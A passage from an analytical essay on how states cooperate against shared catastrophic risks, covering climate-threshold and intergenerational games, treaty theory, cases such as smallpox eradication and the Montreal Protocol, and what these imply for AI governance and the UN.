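| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Players mostly kept their pledges. In unequal groups, the second set of pledges, which covered the last three rounds, averaged €32.60 per group, and the groups paid €31.80. Tavoni and colleagues call the effect of communication dramatic, but they compared only ten groups with ten others, and the rise from two successes to six was not statistically significant by the usual standard. An effect is still plausible, because players in an assurance game want to know what the others will do and have little reason to mislead them.

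The unequal groups also had to decide how much each player would pay. If all six players contributed €2 in each remaining round, the rich would end with €26 each, compared with an average of €20 if nobody contributed. The poor would end with €14 each, no more than they would get on average if nobody contributed. To give the poor a reason to take part, the rich had to pay more than an equal share, and they could pay up to €20 each before they did worse than without cooperation.

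In the groups that succeeded, the rich came close to that limit. They also started early, contributing an average of €3.17 in round 4, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by rich countries is instrumental in avoiding disastrous climate change. But the experiment didn't assign generosity at random, so the successful groups may have contained more cooperative people, both rich and poor. Players also disagreed about fairness, with 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich thinking that the rich should contribute more in the active rounds.

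Inequality can also lead to an unfair division of the work. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), players started with between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones took on too much of the effort. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also reports that the poor contributed a disproportionate share. A negotiator who looked only at whether a group met its target would miss this.

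Messages can help even when they contain no figures. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports better results when players could share how they felt and how they thought the game was going, including in culturally mixed groups. The messages did not sway determined free riders, but worked by keeping cooperative players from giving up when their group fell behind.

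### Leaving something for later groups

Players in the climate games protect their own money, but preventing an existential catastrophe mostly benefits people not yet born. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduces a game in which restraint helps only those who come later. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20 units, each worth about 5 cents. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for another five people. If they take more, all later groups get nothing. After each group, there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow.

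When players chose for themselves, 68 per cent cooperated by taking 10 units or fewer, but no pool survived to the fourth group. A minority who took more was enough to deprive later groups of the pool. If 68 per cent of people cooperate, a random group of five has about a 15 per cent chance of consisting entirely of cooperators and about an 81 per cent chance of having a majority of them.

Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and all of them received the median, or middle, proposal. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. The share of cooperators rose to 88 per cent, probably because people no longer feared that others would waste their sacrifice.

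Voting works in an ordinary public-goods game even if everyone is selfish, because a rule that binds all players makes each of them richer. In this experiment, selfish players would have voted to take everything. The result therefore depended on people caring about strangers in later groups, and coordination alone cannot make people care.

Keeping to a limit of 50 units didn't require much concern for later groups. A group that took 50 units instead of 100 gave up 50, and later groups could expect 200 between them if they showed the same restraint. That is worthwhile for anyone who gives later people's gains at least a quarter of the weight of their own. When the limit was 30 units, a group had to give up 70 so that later groups could expect 120, which is worthwhile only if later people's gains get at least about 58 per cent of the weight. Voting still preserved far more pools than free choice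 did, but the success rate fell by about 15 percentage points for each 10 units taken off the limit.

The vote also had to bind everybody. In one version, three players followed the median of their own proposals while the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under this version, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound all five players.

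This finding has unusually good support. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from the two journals, and 13 produced a significant effect in the original direction. FORRT's database of replications lists *Cooperating with the future* among the successes.

#### Voting when the limit is uncertain

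In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) combined the vote with an uncertain threshold. Some of their 415 online participants knew that a group could safely take 40 units, while others knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50.

| Decision rule | Groups that preserved the pool, known limit | Groups that preserved the pool, uncertain limit |
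|---|---|---|
| Each player chooses | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Median vote | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Uncertainty did little damage here, perhaps because the winning vote applied to all five members, which removed the temptation to take a little extra while the others held back. However, the test was mild because the true limit was always 40, the middle of the range, so a group that chose the midpoint was safe. The test would have been more demanding if the limit had sometimes been 30.

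Without a vote, weaker measures help somewhat. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let players punish members of their own generation, which was partly successful. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, gave players a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the pool themselves. This made them more cooperative, except when they heard recordings of people chatting. The recordings may have made the group seem larger and the players' own chance of benefiting seem smaller.

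### From players to governments

AI has no equivalent of the €120 target. Nobody knows what level of capability would let a system cause a global catastrophe, how much caution would prevent one, or whether there is a single threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, groups did poorly unless they knew the threshold to within about 3 per cent either way, and no estimate of AI risk is nearly that precise. Players in that game also knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Governments don't know the odds with AI, and *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) reports mixed evidence on whether groups do even worse in that position.

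Governments could still agree on a limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Climate negotiators did something similar when they chose 2°C, although Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists have not identified it as the threshold for dangerous warming. An agreed limit gives everyone the same target. In the laboratory, a group that falls one chip short of a known threshold suffers the catastrophe, so the danger deters cheating. But a state that slightly exceeds an agreed limit on computing power may suffer no harm, so inspectors or penalties would have to deter it.

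A shared estimate of the danger, from a body such as the UN's Scientific Panel, might still persuade governments that the loss is large enough to be worth preventing, even if it couldn't establish how much caution is enough. The finding that students gave more after reading about climate research is weak evidence that such information changes behaviour.

The games also leave out the private prize that drives the AI race. If Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew the threshold, a bonus of more than €9.75 for holding back all 15 chips would make free riding profitable, even though it caused the catastrophe. The success rates in these experiments therefore probably overstate the chance of success with AI.

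Small stakes may matter less than they seem to. Players in the online games could earn a bonus of at most about $1, but Hauser and colleagues cite studies of other cooperation games that found similar behaviour in laboratories with stakes about ten times as high. These studies still don't provide evidence about decisions worth billions of dollars.

A more serious difference is that governments decide on behalf of other people. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, came closer to international politics by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. The most successful strategies were extortionate, meaning that players gave less than their share and relied on others to make up the difference. Balmford and colleagues also cite evidence that cooperation can fall when elected representatives make the decisions.

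States have no equivalent of the median vote either. A majority of governments might favour strict limits on frontier AI, but they could not impose them on the few states where companies are building it. Those states would be like the two players whom the partial vote did not bind, whose choices were enough to exhaust most of the pools.

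## What has made states contribute in the past?

States have contributed most reliably to shared goods when they would have gained even by acting alone, or when they would have lost something else, such as trade, by staying out. Appeals to the common interest have achieved much less. Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, because no higher authority can enforce it.

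### A treaty among ten states

Suppose that ten equal states can each make one contribution, which gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of 1 and costs the contributor c. If c is between 1 and 10, no state will contribute for its own benefit, although all of them would gain if all ten did. If k states join a treaty and decide together, each contribution is worth k to the group, so the members contribute only if k is greater than c.

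At c = 3.5, four states join. Each member gets 4 and pays 3.5, a gain of 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop contributing, because each contribution would cost 3.5 and bring the three of them only 3 in total. The state that left would lose its 0.5, so it stays. An outsider gets 4 without paying and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member, so it stays out. A treaty that began with all ten states would shrink for the same reason, because the first state to leave would raise its gain from 6.5 to 9, knowing that the other nine would keep contributing.

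| Cost of a contribution (c) | States that join | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain | Total gain if all ten contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | No outsiders | 5 | 5 |

All ten states join only when the cost of a contribution, c, is 9.5, almost as much as the contribution is worth to the whole world. At c = 1.5, when cooperation could achieve the most, the treaty has two members and produces a fifth of the possible gain. This happens because a member stays only if its departure would make the others stop contributing, and they would stop only if they no longer gained by continuing. That threat is less credible when cooperation is more worthwhile. Wide membership may therefore show only that a treaty has little to offer.

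In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied two models, one of which has states meet repeatedly and lets them renegotiate after one cheats. In both, treaties do little to improve the management of a resource that many countries share. But unlike real states, those in the paper's ten-state example are identical and can neither pay nor punish one another.

### Six cases compared

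| Case | Kind of good | Who paid | How anyone checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication, 1967–80 | Weakest link | Affected countries paid about two-thirds, foreign donors the rest | Outside experts looked for remaining cases | The disease disappeared |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Summation | Rich countries paid for themselves and helped poorer ones | National reports and measurements of the air | Countries phased out over 99% of the chemicals |
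| Climate agreements, since 1992 | Summation | Mostly each country for its own cuts | National reports | World emissions kept rising |
| Asteroid warning and the DART test | Summation for the search, best shot for deflection | Mainly the United States | Telescopes around the world | One successful test |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Mutual restraint | Each state gave up a weapon | No verification body | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
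| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Weakest link for surveillance; vaccine doses are private goods | Still in dispute | Not yet in force | States are still negotiating a key annex |

#### Smallpox

When the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was still killing about 2 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, of which foreign donors paid about $98 million. Eradication has since saved the world more than $1 billion a year, so it repaid its cost within about four months.

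The foreign money was a side payment, the economists' term for a payment from one state to another in return for cooperation. Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox at home but kept vaccinating because travellers could bring it back. The United States alone spent about $150 million on this in 1968. It could have paid every foreign donor's share and recovered the money within about eight months of no longer needing to vaccinate.

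Free riding was therefore a fairly small obstacle, but WHO's member states still approved the smallpox campaign's budget by only two votes in 1966. A campaign to eradicate malaria was going badly at the time, and many governments doubted that eradicating smallpox would go any better.

WHO didn't take governments at their word, since some had concealed outbreaks. It declared a country free of smallpox only after two years without a case, and it sent outside experts to check that the search for cases had been thorough. Inspecting for smallpox was easier than inspecting for a weapon would be, because no government wanted its population to have the disease.

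#### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. As with smallpox, the richest country had reason to act alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that controlling the chemicals would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefit to Americans, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at more than $1 trillion even if no other country took part.

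Other countries still had reasons to stay out, and factories could move to them. The Protocol therefore banned trade in the chemicals between members and non-members. To see how such a penalty works in the ten-state example, suppose that c is 3.5 and that an outsider loses 0.5 for each member that refuses to trade with it. With four members, a fifth state still does better outside, where it gets 2 instead of 1.5. But with six members, a seventh gets 3.5 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it joins, and so do the rest.

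Barrett explains that trade sanctions can turn the decision to join a treaty into an assurance game. Negotiators can then use a minimum participation clause, which delays the treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. In the example, a clause requiring seven members would remove the risk of being among the first to join. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. The consumption requirement ensured that the treaty couldn't take effect without major consumers.

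Poorer countries also wanted money. China and India declined to join until rich countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Such payments can benefit everyone. In the example with four members, a fifth state's contribution would be worth 4 to the existing members and would cost that state 2.5, net of its own benefit. If the members paid it 3, all five would gain. But each member would prefer the other three to pay, so Barrett concludes that side payments alone have almost no effect when enforcement is the main problem. In his account, the fund worked because rich countries already had an enforceable agreement to cut their own emissions, which they could extend to paying for cuts elsewhere.

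*Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world followed by 2010. According to Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol*, every UN member had joined within about two decades, and countries had phased out more than 99 per cent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances.

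Compliance has not been perfect. Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had started to rise again, and in 2019 scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could detect the cheating without entering a factory because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample.

#### Climate change

In 1988, a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. By 2004, emissions had risen by 32 per cent. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg promised to meet the target individually, but none did. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes these failures to free riding.

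Conditional promises were no more successful. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same. Before the 1997 conference in Kyoto, European officials offered a 15 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions on similar terms. Other rich countries rejected both offers.

According to Barrett, a climate treaty must attract broad participation, make members comply, and require large emissions cuts. Achieving one or two of these is much easier than achieving all three. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, agreed in 1992, had almost universal membership and perfect compliance when he wrote, but it didn't require anyone to reduce emissions.

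The Kyoto Protocol set targets for rich countries to cut emissions by about 5 per cent on average. The United States stayed out, while developing countries joined because the treaty didn't limit their emissions. Russia's limit was well above its emissions, which gave it spare permits to sell. Canada promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above that target, and it later withdrew.

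Kyoto also had a minimum participation clause. Such a clause discourages refusal only to the extent that states believe the others won't proceed without them. Suppose that in the ten-state example, at c = 3.5, a treaty takes effect only if all ten states join. If one refuses, the other nine get nothing under the clause but would gain 5.5 each by dropping it and going ahead. The state that refused can expect them to do that, which would give it 9. Kyoto's members didn't drop their clause after the American refusal. But Canada and Japan, which were also worried about losing industry to countries outside the treaty, demanded generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. Granting this credit secured their participation but made the treaty somewhat less effective.

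Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO found that they broke its rules. The European Union (EU) then prepared tariffs on American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin. The EU had reason to carry out its threat, and the United States had too much to lose by leaving the WTO.

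Climate negotiators could use this power by linking issues, so that the benefits of cooperating on one depend on cooperating on another. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions. They would put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the emissions from producing them. A uniform tariff is much simpler than taxing each product by its emissions, because identical products from the same country may have been made with electricity from very different sources.

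In Nordhaus's model, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to keep most countries in the club at a carbon price of $25 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, even tariffs of 10 per cent did not reliably do so. Such a club is therefore better at securing modest cuts than the large ones climate change requires. Nordhaus also wanted to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but powerful countries outside the club would have little reason to accept those changes. Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

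Barrett instead preferred separate agreements for particular gases and industries. Governments later did something like this for hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Du Toit (2023), in *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*, describes how the Protocol's members added them to its list of controlled substances in 2016. This brought the gases under a treaty that already had a fund and trade controls.

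The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target. This made the agreement easy to join but gave members little reason to stay. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the United States' withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

#### Asteroids

Asteroid defence has needed very little bargaining. The International Asteroid Warning Network, set up on the recommendation of a UN committee, has linked observatories in many countries since 2014. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 briefly appeared to have about a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, observers shared their measurements and soon ruled out a collision.

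In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) cost roughly $325 million and shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour, a result confirmed by telescopes around the world. The United States paid most of the cost without a treaty. States might still find it hard to agree on a real deflection, because it could move the point of impact from one country towards another before moving it off the Earth.

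#### Biological weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already ended its own programme in 1969, partly because officials thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so they saw little to lose in giving them up.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme had also prepared smallpox as a weapon. In 1958, the same government had proposed eradicating smallpox, and it donated much of the vaccine.

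The convention still has no body to verify compliance. Negotiators spent several years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. States may also leave existing inspection powers unused. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member at short notice, but that nobody has ever carried one out.

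#### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind any state yet. States cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and 60 of them must then ratify it.

The annex is an attempt to link issues. Countries where a dangerous pathogen appears would quickly share samples and genetic data, and manufacturers that use the system would share the resulting products. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) reports that during a pandemic, participating companies would give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce. WHO would distribute these according to risk and need.

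In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. An outbreak warning helps every country, but a country that provides one can't count on getting vaccine doses in return. The annex would address this by making some doses part of the reward for sharing.

In May 2026 the negotiators missed their first deadline, and governments gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and legally binding contracts. They differ over who would hold the samples and data, on what terms others could use them, and when a company would start to owe something in return. States also disagree over whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only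 minimum terms, with WHO negotiating the rest later. A country that shares a pathogen before companies are firmly committed gives up its bargaining power.

A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. According to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), the Brazilian co-chair reported significant progress on both access and benefits, and three more rounds are due between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. That would be two years after governments adopted the main agreement, and they would still have to ratify it.

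### Do treaties usually achieve their aims?

Six well-known cases can't show how treaties perform on average. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to find out by collecting every quantitative study of the effects of treaties involving more than two countries. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies. They statistically combined the results of 82 of these in a meta-analysis.

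The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). They then compared treaties by subject and design.

Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Among these, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, possibly because negotiators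 weakened them to win everyone's agreement.

The finding on enforcement fits Barrett's theory and the contrast between Montreal and Kyoto. The published plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement and policy area among the comparisons to make, so the team didn't simply notice the pattern after seeing the data.

But a Z-statistic measures how clearly a study detects an effect, not how large the effect is. If one treaty saves an estimated 2 lives with a standard error of 1, its Z-statistic is 2. If another saves an estimated 20 with a standard error of 20, its Z-statistic is 1, even though its estimated benefit is ten times as large. "No measurable effect" can therefore mean that a treaty failed or that the data were too poor to tell. The sample is also small and unlikely to be typical. Nautilus' *Do International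 Treaties Work?* reports that the analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 existing treaties.

States also choose which treaties to join. A treaty looks more effective than it is if the states most likely to sign already behave well, and less effective than it is if states sign because they have a serious problem. Scholars debated this long before Hoffman's review. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract states that would have complied anyway and also change how members behave. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* reports that scholars have turned to experiments because observational data are hard to use.

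The problem is serious for the review's most striking claim, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful effects, including more child labour. Every UN member except the United States has ratified that convention, so there are almost no non-members to compare with members.

It is also harder to measure a treaty's benefits when it provides a global public good, because non-members receive them too. Researchers can detect the benefits of a trade treaty by comparing members with non-members, since members can deny those benefits to outsiders. But a treaty that protects the ozone layer gives people in non-member countries the same protection, so comparing skin cancer rates in member and non-member countries would show no benefit even if the treaty worked perfectly. Researchers can compare emissions instead, but only while some countries remain outside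 the treaty.

Selection may also affect the finding on enforcement, because governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep. Poirier and Hoffman go further than this evidence allows when they say that future treaties without enforcement, outside trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the effort. The smallpox campaign had no sanctions, and it succeeded because it gave countries money for something most of them wanted. The result for oversight and transparency is also a weak guide to AI inspections, because it averages across treaties, many of them on human rights, where a government's abuses rarely threaten other members. Evidence about a rival's behaviour matters much more in an assurance game.

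### What carries over to AI

Proposals for AI treaties often start with the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls these the strongest precedents for binding rules because they combine legal duties with technical inspection. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of states and can't enforce anything by itself, and that an AI agency would face the same limit. The ozone agreements are better evidence of how to get states to join, and the ban on biological weapons is better evidence of what happens when nobody can check compliance.

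The Montreal Protocol's participation clause would be easy to adapt for an AI treaty, which could take effect once it covered a certain share of the world's advanced computing capacity, however many states that involved. Trade penalties may also be possible, since AI developers depend on specialised chips that only a few companies can make. But members would have to be willing to use them against states strong enough to retaliate, since the states building the most advanced AI are among the world's largest economies.

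The role of private companies in the ozone treaty is partly encouraging. Charles Sabel and David Victor found, in research summarised by the International Science Council, that negotiators began with limited agreement about the danger and wrote rules with little detail. Chemical companies and local regulators then worked out the solutions together, and regular monitoring helped sustain cooperation. Governments could likewise start coordinating on AI before they agree on the size of the risk, and they will need developers' expertise.

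The chemical companies, however, could earn money from substitutes for CFCs. A company told not to build a more capable AI system has no obvious substitute to sell, because whatever makes the system dangerous may also make it profitable. It was also safer to learn gradually about ozone, because small mistakes did little damage.

Side payments have similar limits. A fund could pay for safety testing in countries that can't afford it, or give them access to AI in return for accepting rules. This would be fairly cheap, as similar payments were for smallpox eradication and ozone protection. Paying a leading military power to give up a possible advantage in AI would be far more expensive, and its rival would be unlikely to provide the money.

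Past agreements have also moved slowly compared with AI. The Montreal Protocol on ozone took 23 years from its adoption to phase out CFCs globally, whereas AI companies release more capable systems every few months. The protocol partly addressed the problem of slow change by letting members tighten limits on chemicals already covered through a vote that binds everyone, without each state having to ratify the change. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure, though states may be reluctant to accept one where their security is at stake.

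States can sometimes cooperate without a treaty. "Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute" discusses the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on common standards against money laundering and review each other's compliance. A similar arrangement could cover AI chip tracking or incident reporting. It would be more useful against carelessness than against a government determined to cheat.

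A technology's military value is the hardest obstacle to cooperation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that where verification is impossible, researchers draw on other lessons from nuclear arms control, such as norms, transparency and contact between experts. These can reassure a state that would prefer mutual restraint, but the Biological Weapons Convention shows that they can do little about a state that wants a secret advantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that good verification could help bring about agreements, although it acknowledges that they also need substantial political will. There is also little time to detect cheating on an AI agreement. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for about 15 years after the convention was signed before a defector revealed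 its scale in 1989, while developers can train a new AI model in a few months.

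## What can the United Nations add without the power to compel?

The UN can help states reach agreements they already have some reason to want, but it can rarely force a state to pay for protection or give up an advantage. This is a serious limitation, since enforcement was the design feature most clearly linked to success in past treaties. But states that would all prefer to cooperate may still fail to do so because bargaining is expensive, they distrust one another, or they disagree about the facts. An organisation that cannot compel states may be able to help with those problems.

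### Legal powers and money

Article 10 of the United Nations Charter lets the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, discuss almost any international question and make recommendations. Its resolutions generally do not bind states, although it controls the UN's budget.

The Security Council has more power, because members agree under Article 25 of the Charter to "accept and carry out" its decisions (AllAboutLaw, *Are UN resolutions legally enforceable?*). In 2004 the Council used this power in Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution addressed a weakest-link problem, because the fifteen governments on the Council set a minimum standard for all the others. But the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto such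 a decision, so the Council cannot restrain American or Chinese AI developers unless their own government allows it.

The veto also applies to the choice of the Secretary-General, who heads the organisation. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports that the Council had not agreed on a successor after ten informal votes. The leading candidate had support from eleven of the fifteen members, but two of the four opposed to her were permanent members.

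The UN cannot tax people or companies. It charges its members dues, which they are legally obliged to pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). The United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget and China 20 per cent. The main penalty for not paying is mild. A state loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal its dues for the previous two years, as CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* explains.

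The UN can't buy much protection itself. Its regular budget for 2026, which does not cover peacekeeping, is $3.45 billion, while Shulman and Thornley's package of protective measures for the United States would cost nearly $40 billion a year. The budget is $270 million smaller than in 2025, and Yeo (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that this was the largest reduction ever.

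The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* reported that Guterres warned member states of "imminent financial collapse" in a January 2026 letter. Unpaid dues were the main cause, but a 75-year-old accounting rule made the problem worse. The UN had to credit unspent funds to its members at the end of each budget period, even if it had never received the money. The General Assembly changed the rule in June for a four-year trial. According to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the UN would otherwise have had to return $420 million in January 2027. The UN's controller said the only real fix was for every state to pay in full.

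The United States paid $725 million in September, which covered its 2025 dues and preserved its vote. At the end of the month it still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, a total larger than the UN's regular budget for a year. In Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026), an Indian diplomat says one member owes over 90 per cent of the regular arrears, while 141 states have paid this year's dues in full.

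Non-payment on this scale may not be free riding, because a free rider wants what the others are paying for, and the American government seems to doubt the UN's value. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said in November that the UN had not played a significant role in a major global crisis for a long time. Infobae's *Marco Rubio pidió una reforma de la ONU* (2026) also reports an American official's warning that further payments will depend on reform. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large ally could gain by threatening to stop paying, because it values the common protection most. The American threat is more credible, probably because the American government values the UN less than many smaller members do.

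The United States is also leaving parts of the UN system. In January 2026 it left the World Health Organization, and President Trump ordered his government to withdraw from 66 international bodies. Of these, 31 belong to the UN, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and UN Women. The United States remains a member of the UN itself and keeps its veto.

### How a meeting can change what states do

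The political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term "soft power" in 1990 for the ability to get what one wants through attraction, without force or payment. Nye was writing mainly about the United States, which can also use force and money. The UN has few other means of influence, so it depends heavily on governments accepting it as legitimate.

Convening means bringing parties together in a setting they accept and setting the agenda. Some of its benefits require very little soft power. A government that thinks the UN is useless may still find it convenient to meet 192 others in one building.

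#### Cheaper bargaining

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that self-interested governments support international institutions partly because agreements take a lot of effort to negotiate. Governments have to find partners, learn what they want, draft a text and check who has kept to it. If all 193 UN members negotiated in pairs, they would need 18,528 separate negotiations. A permanent forum gives them one place to meet, with procedures and staff they can reuse for the next problem.

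In the ten-state treaty example, with a cost of 3.5 per contribution, four states formed a stable treaty and each gained only 0.5 from it. If negotiating had cost each of them 0.6, they wouldn't have formed it, and the world would have lost a total gain of 26. A forum that lowered the negotiating cost to 0.1 would save the treaty, but the treaty would still have four members instead of ten, because lower negotiating costs don't change the incentive to free ride.

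The ozone negotiations followed a similar pattern. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed the UN Environment Programme, brought the most important delegations together in small informal meetings and gave them his own draft to work from. This made a deal easier to reach, but reluctant countries joined largely because of the trade ban and the fund.

#### Knowing what others intend

Suppose two governments would each restrain their AI developers if they were confident the other would do the same. A private message helps, but the sender can't be sure the receiver believed it, and the receiver can't be sure the sender knows it was believed. A public announcement with both present removes some of this doubt, because each hears the other's promise and knows the other heard its own. Game theorists call information like this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the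 others know it, and so on.

A public promise can still be a lie. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player may want the other side to cooperate whether or not it plans to cooperate itself. In the two-developer game, when the expected loss from catastrophe was 2, a developer that planned to race got 2 if its rival was cautious and 0 if its rival raced. It would therefore promise to be cautious, just as an honest developer would, so its rival couldn't tell from the promise alone whether it was honest.

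Such promises have some value because a developer that expects its rival to be cautious does better by keeping its word, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Players in the Magdeburg climate experiment also mostly kept their nonbinding pledges. Public declarations can therefore strengthen trust in an assurance game, but they can't solve a prisoner's dilemma.

#### A point to agree on

States may all want an agreement but have no obvious reason to choose one version over another. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people solve such problems by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place, many chose Grand Central Station. A UN resolution can create a focal point by making one version of an agreement stand out.

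A recommendation is most useful for weakest-link goods. When ten states each guarded one link, any common level of protection from 0 to 11 was stable. If they expected one another to stop at 3, a recommendation of 11 could raise protection to 11 without penalties, provided all of them believed it. With a summation good, the same recommendation would give none of them a reason to buy more.

The UN may also recommend too low a level of protection. E-International Relations' *Why Have Resolutions of the UN General Assembly* describes a common criticism of the Assembly, that it is a "talking shop" whose decisions reflect the lowest common denominator. If three states want 9, 5 and 1 units of protection and all must approve the text, it will recommend 1. This does little harm with a weakest-link good, because the third state would have held everyone's protection down to 1 anyway. But if protection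 depends on the sum of contributions, a weak text may give the first two states a respectable excuse to do less, and the total could fall from 15 to 3.

The *soft law* entry in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that international organizations often use vague wording to reach consensus, but that precise recommendations can have an effect even when they are not binding. The General Assembly can also decide by vote, so a single objector cannot always weaken its texts.

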